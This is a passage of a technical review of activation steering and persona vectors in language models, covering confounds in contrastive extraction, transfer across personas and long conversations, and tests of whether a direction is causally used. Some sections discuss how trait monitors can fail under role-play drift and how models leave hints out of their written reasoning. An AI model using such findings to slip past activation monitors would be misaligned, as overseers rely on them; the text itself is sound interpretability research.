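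The paper doesn't report the cosine between the steering vector and the direction that separates the two output words. Its text says that no steering strength fixed the failures without damaging other answers, but its table lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5. The evidence for a label effect at 1.5 is therefore strong, but the claim that no weaker setting works is doubtful. The paper also gives two different accounts of the extraction data. In one, the successes are mostly entailment questions and the failures mostly contradictions, which would make the type of question a further confound. In the other, both sets contain only contradictions.

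### What replaces the letters in free text

Persona-vector pipelines have no answer letters, so the NormBank numbers don't apply to them. They also usually read activations near the middle of the model, where the letter effect was weaker. But activations there still reflect the words the model is about to write, and the pipeline averages them over replies whose wording differs systematically between the two sets of prompts. Stock phrases can therefore affect the direction as the letters did. If kind prompts often lead to "I can't help with that" and evil prompts to "Sure, here's how", the direction will partly separate refusing from complying.

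*Disentangling Steering Vectors* provides evidence that directions extracted from free text pick up topics and refusals. The researchers took prompts and responses from a safety dataset, with the most harmful examples on one side and safe ones on the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each input from a few of its learned directions, in this case about four of 16. To name each direction, the researchers steered the model with it and had GPT-5.4 describe how the text changed.

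The "unsafe" difference included parts for cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking and disinformation. These topics are common in harmful conversations, but a direction built from them could also react to a harmless discussion of computer security. Other parts made the model call the request illegal or leave out the requested details, so the side labelled "unsafe" also contributed a tendency to refuse. In a separate contrast between medical and general text, one part mainly increased the use of the word "patients", which shows that a single common word can also become part of a difference.

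In the same work, the researchers measured how consistent each vector's effects were. A judge named the most prominent concept that steering added to each of 128 responses, and the researchers measured how similar the names were. The parts usually had more consistent effects than the whole vector. In Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, for example, average similarity was 0.55 for the parts and 0.19 for the whole. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13, where the whole "unsafe" vector scored 0.50 and the parts scored 0.44, because the whole vector mostly introduced cyberattacks. A vector can therefore have consistent effects and still represent the wrong thing.

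Filtering responses can add a topic difference even when both sides start with the same questions. Suppose a model plays an evil character when asked about office politics but refuses when asked about weapons, and the filter removes those refusals. If the researcher keeps the kind replies about weapons, the evil side is mostly about office politics, while the kind side covers both topics. Subtracting the kind mean from the evil mean then gives a direction that points partly away from weapons.

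The effect of length is harder to judge. The pipeline averages over tokens, so a longer reply doesn't automatically have a larger activation. But late tokens have more text before them and often serve a different purpose, such as summing up or offering further help. If kind replies are longer, their average includes more of these tokens. Tone could affect the activations at nearly every word, especially when one instruction describes a theatrical villain.

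The table separates confounds that researchers have measured from those that follow only from how the pipeline works.

| Confound | Measured evidence | Expected in free-text persona directions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Gao and colleagues | No |
| Output label | Yuan and Vlachos | As stock phrases |
| Topic | *Disentangling Steering Vectors* | Yes, if the sides cover different questions |
| Refusal | *Disentangling Steering Vectors* | Yes, especially for harmful traits |
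| Particular words | *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, for medical text | Yes, especially words from the instruction |
| Playing a role | Kim and Choi's shared component, for simple preferences and emotions | Mostly when the opposite is a neutral prompt |
| Length and tone | None in these studies | Plausible, size unknown |

### Remedies and their limits

For multiple choice, the simplest remedy is to vary the letters during extraction. Gao and colleagues computed a direction under each of the six letter assignments, averaged them and restored the original length. In the larger test, the letter effect minus the meaning effect fell from 0.58 to −0.96. The meaning effect became larger than the letter effect in Llama and Gemma, but remained slightly smaller in Mistral. The apparent steering effect under the original assignment dropped from 4.62 to 1.26. This is close to the 1.36 or so predicted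 by the additive estimate, in which averaging leaves only the meaning contribution of 1.01 and rescaling multiplies it by about 1.34. When the model had to answer with the label words, the averaged direction worked better than the original. But the test used the same six assignments as the extraction, so it doesn't show that the direction would work with a new answer format.

Free-text prompts can be balanced in the same way. A researcher worried about theatrical tone could write four kinds of instruction: cruel and theatrical, cruel and plain, kind and theatrical, and kind and plain. Weighting the four equally cancels the effect of tone, provided that tone affects cruel and kind replies in the same way. The number of combinations doubles with each added confound, and the model may not follow the instructions fully. A "kind and curt" reply could still be warmer and longer than a "cruel and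 curt" one, so the researcher needs to check the replies as well as the instructions.

Matching the two sets takes less work. If one side's answer to a question fails the filter, the researcher can drop the other side's answer too, which keeps the questions identical. Cutting all replies at the same number of tokens, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did, limits differences in length. But matching can remove part of the trait. If people recognise rudeness partly by its brevity, a direction extracted from equally long replies will miss that part. Leaving brevity out is probably right for a monitor of rude intent, but a vector meant to make a model sound rude may need it.

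To remove the effect of playing a role, the opposite prompts can assign another role instead of the plain assistant. Contrasting an evil character with a pirate removes some of what all characters have in common, but it also subtracts the pirate's slang. Averaging over many characters reduces this problem because each one's peculiarities have little weight. A direction from an evil-versus-kind contrast could also include a departure from the model's normal behaviour. Chat models are usually trained to be helpful, so playing a kind character requires little change, while playing an evil one means acting against that training. Comparing the direction with those for harmless but unusual characters would help to show how much of this departure it includes.

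Another option is to remove a known confound after extraction. If $c$ is a direction of length 1 for the confound, the corrected vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot c)\,c$$

This removes everything along $c$, including any part of the trait that lies there. If the true trait direction has a cosine of 0.6 with $c$, even a perfect trait vector will have a cosine of only 0.8 with the true direction after the correction. The direction $c$ usually comes from contrastive prompts too, and can have its own confounds. The corrected vector may also contain little that is useful. When Gao and colleagues removed the part of their vector that affected the letters, the meaning effect didn't increase. Yuan and Vlachos suggest removing the directions of the output words, balancing the labels, and swapping them in the data, but didn't test these remedies.

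Removing part of a vector can still show what effect that part had. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, steering with the full "unsafe" vector raised a score for complying with harmful requests in only one of four combinations of model and layer. Removing a refusal part from the vector raised the score from 0.057 to 0.352 in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13 and from 0.014 to 0.084 in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, but changed it little at the later layers. So at the earlier layers, the refusal part had been counteracting the rest of the vector.

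Random and shuffled controls test whether any vector of the same length would have the same effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested random directions and directions computed after flipping each response's trait label with a probability of one half. They used three random seeds for each control, four traits and five training checkpoints. Both controls had effects close to zero, and the real directions' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. These results rule out the possibility that the effects come merely from disturbing the model. But shuffling the labels scrambles the confounds along with the trait, so these controls can't separate the two. For example, a direction that mostly captured a menacing tone would pass both controls if the judge scored menacing text as evil.

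The shuffled control can also mislead. When Yuan and Vlachos randomized their success and failure labels, the resulting vector still turned every answer into "contradiction", as the real one had. They attribute this to the vector's alignment with the label direction, which could arise by chance. A random split usually leaves slightly more "contradiction" answers on one side, and they rescaled every vector to a fixed length before adding it. If the activations differ mainly in the output word, rescaling turns that small imbalance into a full-strength label vector. Its sign is random, so about half of all shuffles should push the other way, and a researcher needs several shuffles to interpret the result. Free-text replies vary in many more ways, which may be why the same control had almost no effect for persona directions.

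Researchers who split a vector into parts don't have to guess the confounds beforehand. But the method in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* relies on language models to name the parts, judge their relevance and discard overlapping ones. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen activation differences reproduced some of the gain in consistency, though the autoencoder's parts still did better in most settings. Researchers also have to choose the number of parts. With 16 directions, "cyberattacks" may appear as one part, and with more it might split into several. Someone then has to decide which of the named parts belong to the trait. For "unsafe", it seems reasonable to remove cyberattacks as a topic, but advice on avoiding detection, which also appeared among the parts, could be either a topic or an aspect of the behaviour.

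## Testing a direction under other personas and in new contexts

Researchers usually extract a trait direction from a model in its default role as an assistant, then use it in conversations that look quite different. For example, a direction from short questions might end up monitoring a long role-play. There are two ways to test whether it still works there:

- **Transfer:** Keep the old direction and check whether it still steers or reads the trait in the new setting.
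- **Re-extraction:** Compute the direction again in the new setting, from the same contrast, and compare it with the old one.

The two tests can give conflicting results. Very different vectors can steer equally well, so a direction may transfer even if re-extraction gives a low cosine similarity. A monitor can also fail even when the cosine is 1. Suppose a persona adds the same vector $c$ to every activation. This vector cancels in the difference of means, so re-extraction gives the same direction. But every projection shifts by $c \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, so a monitor whose threshold was right for the default assistant could flag everything or nothing.

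A persona therefore changes a direction only if it shifts the trait side and the opposite side differently. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, measured this kind of interaction for tasks. Xu gave small Gemma and Qwen models four prompts: a plain one, one with a persona such as Yoda, one with a task such as writing a haiku, and one with both. With $h$ for the activation, the interaction is

$$(h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{persona}}) - (h_{\text{task}} - h_{\text{plain}})$$

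The left bracket is the task direction under the persona, and the right bracket is the same direction without it, so the interaction is exactly the change we would find by re-extracting the direction under the persona. At the last prompt token in layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, the combined effect of persona and task had a median cosine of 0.874 with the sum of their separate effects. At that cosine, the interaction must be at least 49% as long as the combined effect.

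Xu found that leaving out the interaction at that token at layer 10 hardly changed the next ten tokens, but leaving it out at layer 18 changed them a lot. This may not mean that earlier layers are better for directions that must work under several personas, because the persona text was still in the prompt and later layers could have used it to make up for the change. When Xu subtracted the whole persona effect at layer 14, 15 of 24 replies still contained persona-specific words, compared with 16 of 24 without any change, which suggests that later layers did so. The interaction might also be smaller for traits, because researchers average over many questions to find trait directions, while Xu compared single prompts for tasks.

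### Forty behaviours with changed prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in an early systematic study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They extracted CAA directions from 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They then steered each model at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the logit difference rose with the multiplier, a slope they call steerability.

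Even with unchanged prompts, steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had made A and B the trait answer equally often, and had done the same for "Yes" and "No", but steering still worked better with some arrangements than others. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No", and the easier letter differed between datasets. Balancing can remove a constant letter effect from the direction, but it can't make a model equally easy to steer towards both answers.

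Tan and colleagues created new settings by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour to the system prompt or the start of the user's message. For the dataset that tests whether the model thinks it is unobserved, the instructions were "You believe you are not being watched by humans" and the reverse. Directions that worked well with the original prompts mostly worked with the changed prompts, though somewhat less well on average. The researchers divided the old direction's steerability in the new setting by the steerability of a direction extracted in that setting. They also computed the cosines between directions from different settings.

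| Rank correlation between | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability with original prompts and with changed prompts | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Gap in unsteered behaviour and success of transfer | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Gap in unsteered behaviour and cosine after re-extraction | −0.63 | −0.86 |

The more the unsteered model's behaviour differed between two settings, the less similar the directions from those settings were and the worse they tended to transfer. This is a problem for steering in practice, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

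The low cosines may have a simple cause. After the instruction "You believe you are not being watched by humans", the trait answer is the one the model would expect. After the reverse instruction, the same answer is surprising. The activation at a filled-in answer could reflect both the trait and how well the answer fits its context. If $t$ is the trait part, $e$ is the part for an expected answer, and $m_c$ measures how strongly context $c$ favours the trait answer, then

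$$v_c = t + m_c\,e$$

If $t$ and $e$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $m_c$ is $0.5$ after one instruction and $-0.5$ after the other, the cosine between the two directions is $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$, even though the trait part is the same in both. This would also explain why the gap in behaviour predicted the cosine better than it predicted transfer, as long as $e$ has little effect on steering.

Later studies support the finding about individual questions but give less reason to expect transfer. Braun found the same unreliability in 36 of these behaviours. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) concludes that steering vectors are reliable only within the distribution that produced them, and that realistic conversations are especially difficult. That conclusion depends partly on a judge model that the researchers hadn't checked against human ratings for these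 tasks.

Tan and colleagues also concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many showed no improvement from steering, or got worse. They used other methods, including function vectors, so they didn't directly test Tan and colleagues' claim about CAA. The two results are also compatible, because behaviours can have the same order of steerability in two models even if steering works much better in one.

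### Directions under a persona

Tan and colleagues instructed the model to show a trait or its opposite. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, instead extracted trait directions again while the model was prompted to adopt personas unrelated to the trait. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering affected the model and how well probes worked. The paper infers that probes and steering vectors may get worse as a model moves away from the standard assistant.

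*The Assistant Axis* found that models sometimes drift from their default persona and begin to behave in harmful or bizarre ways. A monitor matters most in these conversations, but a direction tested only on the default assistant may be least accurate in them.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a fixed direction for factuality, not a character trait, through conversations. In Gemma 3 27B, they filled in "Yes" or "No" as the answer to factual questions and trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier's direction separated them well until the user announced an "opposite day". After a few reversed answers, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones.

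Normally, the true answer is also the answer the model should give, so the classifier could have been relying on either property. This ambiguity is the same as the one between $t$ and $e$. Lampinen and colleagues reduced it by adding opposite-day examples to the training data, so that a direction that tracked only the expected answer would no longer fit.

The improved direction still failed in longer conversations. In one of them, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed this conversation as if Gemma had written it, though it hadn't. Afterwards, Gemma still answered 95% of general factual questions correctly, and the direction still ranked true answers above false ones. On questions about chakras, Gemma's accuracy fell from 78% to 0%, and the direction ranked false answers above true ones.

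The model's role seems to have mattered more than the topic. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. The readings changed much less after science-fiction stories, which the prompt openly presented as fiction.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that the effect of steering could reverse. They extracted another direction just before the answer, and steering with it normally pushed the model towards "Yes". It still did so in a conversation about consciousness, but after the chakra conversation it pushed the model towards "No". A direction that transfers to one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

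The readings changed less in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter one. Many studies of trait directions use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they may underestimate how much a direction depends on context in larger models.

### One behaviour with four cues

A persona can change both the trait and its setting, since a ruthless lawyer and a nervous poet may be assertive in different ways. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* avoids much of this problem by keeping the behaviour the same and changing what prompts it. The researchers added a hint towards a wrong answer to each question and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed it, or a tip from unauthorised access to a system.

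If a model has a general direction for disclosing hints, the directions from all four cues should share it, whatever else each one contains.

To find a direction for each type of hint, the researchers took the average activation on responses that mentioned the hint and subtracted the average on responses that left it out. In Gemma-3 12B, the directions for the professor, metadata and unauthorised-tip hints had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, but the grading-code direction aligned with none of them. In the two smaller models, the directions did not align consistently.

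These cosines reflect differences in layer as well as cue, because the researchers took each direction from the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention the hint. In Gemma-3 12B, this was layer 15 for the professor, 12 for the metadata, 7 for the grading code and 41 for the tip. A second set of directions came from a single layer in each model, using responses filled in from templates instead of the model's own. These directions aligned well in all three models.

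| Model | Own responses, different layers | Templates, one layer (average) | Own responses and templates, same cue and layer | Change in share of responses mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | No consistent alignment | 0.88 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | No consistent alignment | 0.71 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.49 to 0.82 for three of four cues | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.07 |

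The template directions may agree so well because the templates use similar wording for every cue. In the smaller models, the template direction for the professor cue had little in common with the direction from the model's own responses, even at the same layer. High agreement between template directions therefore doesn't show that those models disclose different cues in the same way. Extracting all four directions from the models' own responses at one layer would allow a fairer comparison.

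The paper compares the high cosines in Gemma-3 12B with cosines between random vectors, which is too low a baseline. In Gemma-3 4B, the directions for the grading code and the tip had a cosine of −0.84, which is hard to explain if both represent disclosure. A few dimensions with very large values may dominate the differences, and small imbalances in the data may then determine the sign. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the directions at the same layers would show how often cosines this large arise without any link to the behaviour.

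In the transfer test, directions from other cues increased disclosure about as much as the direction from the cue under test. The size of the effect depended mainly on the cue under test, with a correlation of 0.87, although shared sampling noise inflated this figure. The effects were small, and with about 137 test questions per cue, an advantage of a few percentage points for the matching direction would be easy to miss.

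### Fragile extraction or a different representation

Suppose directions from two contexts have a cosine similarity of 0.4, and sampling noise is too small to explain a value this low. The model may represent the trait in the same way in both contexts, while the prompts add different confounds to each direction. Better prompts would solve that problem. Alternatively, the model may represent the trait differently in each context, in which case a monitor would need several directions or a method that takes the context into account.

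The opposite-day result supports fragile extraction, because better training data made the direction more robust. The chakra conversation is harder to explain this way, since the improved direction reversed there too. The direction may instead have tracked what the model's current character treats as true. If so, it kept its meaning throughout, and "factuality" was the wrong name for it. A character playing opposite day knows its answers are wrong, while the character in the chakra conversation presents its false answers as true. Lampinen and colleagues likewise interpret the changes as role-play, not as a change in what the model believes.

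The workshop paper's results fit both explanations. Differences that are consistent across traits and personas are unlikely to be sampling noise. But a persona that exaggerates everything could add similar confounds to every trait, and those confounds could also affect steering and probes.

A better test would extract directions in two contexts, A and B, and use each direction in both. Let $s_{AB}$ be the effect on the trait of a direction from A when used in B, and define the other effects in the same way. Some contexts are easier to steer in than others, so comparing $s_{AA}$ with $s_{AB}$ alone could mislead. The ratio

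$$R = \frac{s_{AA}\,s_{BB}}{s_{AB}\,s_{BA}}$$

corrects for this. If the trait has the same representation in both contexts, and each context only makes steering easier or harder by a constant factor, then $R = 1$. If each context has its own representation, directions should work better where they came from, and $R$ should be above 1. The description and dialogue directions for evil in OLMo-3-7B, from Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiment, give $R = (11.2 \times 18.8)/(21.5 \times 8.8) \approx 1.1$, so they show little sign of an advantage on their own kind of test.

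Steering alone can't settle the question. The researcher should also write two independent sets of prompts for each context, balance the known confounds, and extract a direction from each set, then compare the cosines between directions from the same context with those between directions from different contexts. A third test is to fit one direction to many contexts and try it on new ones.

| Test | Fragile extraction | Different representations |
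|---|---|---|
| Cosine between contexts, with balanced prompts | Close to the cosine within a context | Clearly lower than within a context |
| Ratio $R$ | Near 1 | Above 1 |
| One direction fitted to many contexts, used in new ones | Works | Fails |

The third test would be especially useful for the chakra conversation. A researcher could look for a direction that separates true from false answers both before and after many such role-plays, then test it on role-plays about other topics. If the direction also worked there, that would show that the model still represented the facts while playing a character that denied them. A failure would be less conclusive, because the training conversations might have been too few or too similar, or the model might encode the facts in a way that no single direction can capture.

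## What a steering test shows about a direction

Researchers usually validate a trait direction by steering with it. If adding the "evil" direction makes the model's replies more evil, they conclude that the direction extracted from their prompts is the model's representation of evil. *PERSONA* validates its Big Five directions this way. The judge's scores for each trait rise steadily as the steering coefficient grows, and negative coefficients suppress the trait.

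A successful steering test shows that a direction can control the trait, but not that it is the only direction that can. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many others would produce the same outputs.

### The null-space argument

Their four-step argument uses the Jacobian, a table with a row for each output and a column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the row's output changes as the column's number changes. The outputs here are the logits, the model's raw scores for every possible next token.

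1. If steering is weak, the outputs change in proportion to it: $o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian.
2. The null space of $J$ is the set of vectors $n$ for which $Jn = 0$. Adding such a vector to the activation leaves every output where it was.
3. Therefore $J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$, so steering with $v + n$ has the same effect as steering with $v$.
4. Any multiple of $n$ works equally well, so infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, have the same effect.

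For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the model has one output, $o = h_1 h_2$. On a prompt with activation (1, 2), the Jacobian is (2, 1), and its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −2). Steering with (1, 0), (2, −2) or (0, 2) raises the output at the same rate, 2, even though (2, −2) is (1, 0) plus a null vector and (0, 2) is perpendicular to (1, 0). We therefore can't tell from the output on this prompt which of the three is the trait direction.

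A second prompt can distinguish the three vectors. If its activation is (2, 1), the Jacobian is (1, 2), and the vectors now change the output at rates of 1, −2 and 4. Only the zero vector leaves the output unchanged on both prompts.

The argument therefore holds only if all prompts share a null space. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explicitly define the null space for a whole set of inputs and warn that a change with no effect in one set of contexts can alter behaviour in another. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt, but their proof works with one Jacobian at a time. They suggest that different prompts share a null space because the prompts all probe the same part of the output space, but they assume this without measuring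 it.

I doubt that a large shared null space exists for the full set of logits. A model scores tens of thousands of tokens, so the Jacobian has far more rows than columns, and its shape doesn't force many directions to have exactly zero effect. Many directions may have small effects, which would leave the outputs similar but not identical.

The argument is much stronger for trait scores, the evidence that researchers actually use. If we treat the expected score on each test question as one output, a test with 100 questions has a Jacobian with 100 rows. If activations have 4,096 numbers, at least 3,996 independent directions leave all 100 scores unchanged under weak steering, in any model. Adding questions shrinks this space, but few steering tests have thousands of questions.

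Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions from the earliest usable checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The early directions still steered the finished base model and the chat models trained from it, though directions from later checkpoints generally had larger effects.

### Adding a perpendicular vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using their directions for the five traits discussed earlier. They steered with a direction $v$, then with $v$ plus a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to $v$, and had classifiers score the replies to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything under 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait,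 the mean effect size was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

Those values are about what sampling noise alone would produce. If the two sets of replies are independent, comparing two identical treatments with 100 replies each would give a mean absolute $d$ of about 0.11. The perpendicular vectors therefore had no detectable effect on most trait scores.

But we would expect this even if the model had exactly one direction for each trait. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost no component along any given direction, so adding one to $v$ leaves the component along $v$ almost unchanged. The paper doesn't give the length of $v$, which determines how far the added vector turns it. If $v$ has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 6 degrees. The experiment shows that steering tolerates some random noise in the vector.

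A larger run with 50 random vectors per trait gave mean effect sizes from 0.08 to 0.29. Three of the ten combinations of trait and model exceeded the 0.2 threshold: sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama.

The researchers also varied the topic and genre of the prompts. Most effects stayed small, but effect sizes for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used for extraction, where we would expect the closest agreement. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores, but Cohen's $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so extra variance makes it smaller. A shortage of prompts is a more plausible explanation. According to the appendix, 50 test prompts covered three conditions. If that means about 17 per condition, $d$ has a standard error of about 0.34. A few values near 0.7 could then be noise, but the test would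 also be too noisy to establish equivalence.

### Two directions that nearly oppose each other

Another of their experiments looks more impressive because it compares two directions that weren't built from each other. One was the difference of means, and the other was the first principal component, the direction in which the activations for the same prompts vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by effect sizes below 0.27 in every case. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the effect size was 0.19.

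It is hard to see how two such vectors could both steer well. If they have the same length and their effects add linearly, the principal component contains the difference of means reversed and scaled by 0.54. For the principal component to steer equally well, its remaining part would have to be 1.8 times as effective per unit of length as the difference of means.

A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the classifier's scores much, which would also make the effect size between them small. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the software could just as easily have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of 0.54. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the classifier scores at several steering strengths, but they don't report the effect size of steering against no steering, which we need to interpret the comparison.

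The difference of means and the principal component do behave differently in a test that steering clearly affects. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared them on seven multiple-choice behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, choosing the best multiplier for each. The difference of means did better on every behaviour, by 6 to 48 percentage points. For corrigibility, the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the difference of means and 62% with the principal component. In their plots, the principal component was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the two sets of answers.

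### How much of the space is inert?

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space. They collected activations for 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix, and counted the singular values above 0.01. This gave ranks of 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen. They report that 94% of the space in Llama and 86 to 88% in Qwen is inert.

The first of three problems with these figures is arithmetic. The paper defines the null fraction as the share of dimensions that remain after subtracting the rank. For a rank of 57 in 4,096 dimensions, that is 98.6%, not the reported 94.3%. All six reported fractions equal one minus the rank divided by 1,000, so the calculation seems to have used 1,000 instead of each model's actual number of dimensions.

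The sample size is a more serious problem. The covariance matrix of 200 activations has a rank of at most 199. A model with 4,096 dimensions would therefore appear at least 95% inert by this method, even if every dimension mattered.

The covariance matrix describes how activations vary, while the Jacobian describes how the outputs respond to changes in activations. A direction along which natural activations never vary could still have a large effect when a researcher pushes the model along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between the covariance matrix and the Jacobian.

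Their measurements of logits are evidence against a large null space. For each trait, they measured how far steering with $v$ moved the next-token logits, and how much further the logits moved when they also added a random perpendicular vector of the same length. A large null space should make the second shift small. For example, if 94% of the dimensions had no effect and $v$ lay entirely in the other 6%, the second shift should be about a quarter of the first. Instead it was 54 to 84% of the first in Llama and 85 to 105% in Qwen.

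The paper instead divides the shift in the logits from adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ by the shift from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. Even if the logits responded equally to every direction, this ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, because the distance from $v$ to $v + v_\perp$ is the length of $v$, while the distance from $v$ to an unrelated random vector is $\sqrt{2}$ times that. Venkatesh and Kurapath take their ratios of 0.47 to 0.73 as a sign that perpendicular additions are less disruptive, but the average for Qwen was 0.71, the same as this baseline.

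The experiments suggest that perpendicular vectors change the outputs considerably, but in ways the trait classifiers mostly don't detect. This supports the argument that trait scores, the usual measure of behaviour, can't single out one direction, although the model's full outputs may well distinguish between the candidates.

### A different problem from prompt dependence

Two researchers compute their flattery vectors from activations, not from the model's outputs, and their choice of prompts, responses, layer and token positions determines each vector. The null space therefore doesn't explain why the vectors differ. Im and Li prove that, among all vectors, the difference of means minimises the average squared distance between each shifted opposite-side activation and its trait-side partner.

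Venkatesh and Kurapath say their result holds for "white-box" access, in which the researcher can read the activations at one layer. But their proof compares only effects downstream of that layer. The researcher can use the activations to distinguish $v$ from $v + n$, because projections onto the two differ wherever natural activations vary along $n$.

The two problems can therefore occur separately. With perfect prompts, many other vectors would still steer as well as the difference of means. And even if steering results could identify a single direction, different prompts would still give different vectors, at most one of which could be right. Both problems affect the choice between two vectors. Much of the difference between the vectors may have little effect on the trait score, which would help explain why vectors from different prompt forms can steer alike.

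For any one vector, the open question is whether the model itself uses that direction when it shows the trait without steering.

### Control and use

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims that a steering result can seem to support at once. The table applies them to a malice direction.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Association | Projections separate malicious from harmless replies in new texts |
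| Control | Adding the direction changes how malicious the replies are |
| Sufficiency | Giving a harmless case the projection from a matched malicious case makes the reply malicious |
| Use | Giving a malicious case the projection from a matched harmless case makes the reply harmless |

The last two tests use only values that the model produces by itself. With $p(h)$ for the projection of an activation and $q$ for the value taken from the matched case, the researcher sets

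$$h \leftarrow h + \big(q - p(h)\big)\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Che and Li divide the resulting change in behaviour by the natural difference between the two cases. A result of 1 in the sufficiency test means the projection reproduces the whole difference. In a second test of use, called rescue, they make a change earlier in the model that removes the behaviour, then restore the natural projection and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

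Ordinary steering often pushes activations well outside their natural range. On Braun's scale, where the two sets average 1 and −1, adding $\alpha v$ raises a reading by $2\alpha$. A coefficient of 1 moves the average opposite-side activation to the trait-side average, and a coefficient of 2.5 moves it to 4. If $d'$ is 3, a reading of 4 is 4.5 standard deviations above the trait-side average.

The result of a steering test can depend heavily on how strongly the direction is added. Che and Li tested a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active when the model reads about people or things it doesn't know. In earlier work, adding this feature at about twice the length of the activation made the model decline almost every question about unknown entities. Che and Li found that values within the natural range barely changed how often the model declined. A separately fitted refusal direction did have an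 effect at natural values, so the weak result isn't simply due to an insensitive test.

The same tests were also run on differences of means between known and unknown entities, which are closer to trait directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sufficiency test gave a strong effect, but removal and rescue gave weak ones. In Gemma, removal had a stronger effect, while sufficiency and rescue were weak. So the same method found a direction in Llama that could make the model decline to answer, though the model seemed to depend on it little. The direction it found in Gemma mattered more to that behaviour but wasn't enough to produce it alone. Declining to answer isn't a character trait, however, and nobody seems to have run the full set of tests on persona vectors.

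### Getting the right behaviour by the wrong route

Large steering coefficients aren't the only way to produce unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues give an example in which adding a difference of means *once* is enough. A small network sorts four-number activations into two classes:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A, as intended. But the last number is now negative, which never happens naturally. This turns on a unit that computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and is active only when that sum is positive. The new classification depends entirely on this unit, which is inactive for all four natural activations. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also changes the classification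 to A, but through a unit that is naturally active for class A.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether successful steering relies on pushing later neurons outside their natural range. They steered four language models on tasks such as subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she", then kept later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs and checked how much of the steered decision survived. Even with coefficients of up to 5, at most 0.2% of the successful difference-of-means interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range.

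That is reassuring about only one kind of wrong route. Liu and Chen checked their method by planting hidden pathways in the same models. The method detected 80 to 94% of the misleading successes when individual neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural. Traits may also differ from grammar, since they involve long replies and have no single correct word.

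Optimised directions carry a greater risk of working through shortcuts than differences of means do. On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained a direction to produce the desired answer, 81 to 100% of its successes went through planted pathways detectable from individual neurons. A difference of means isn't fitted to the output, so its construction doesn't favour such shortcuts.

### Controls that strengthen a steering test

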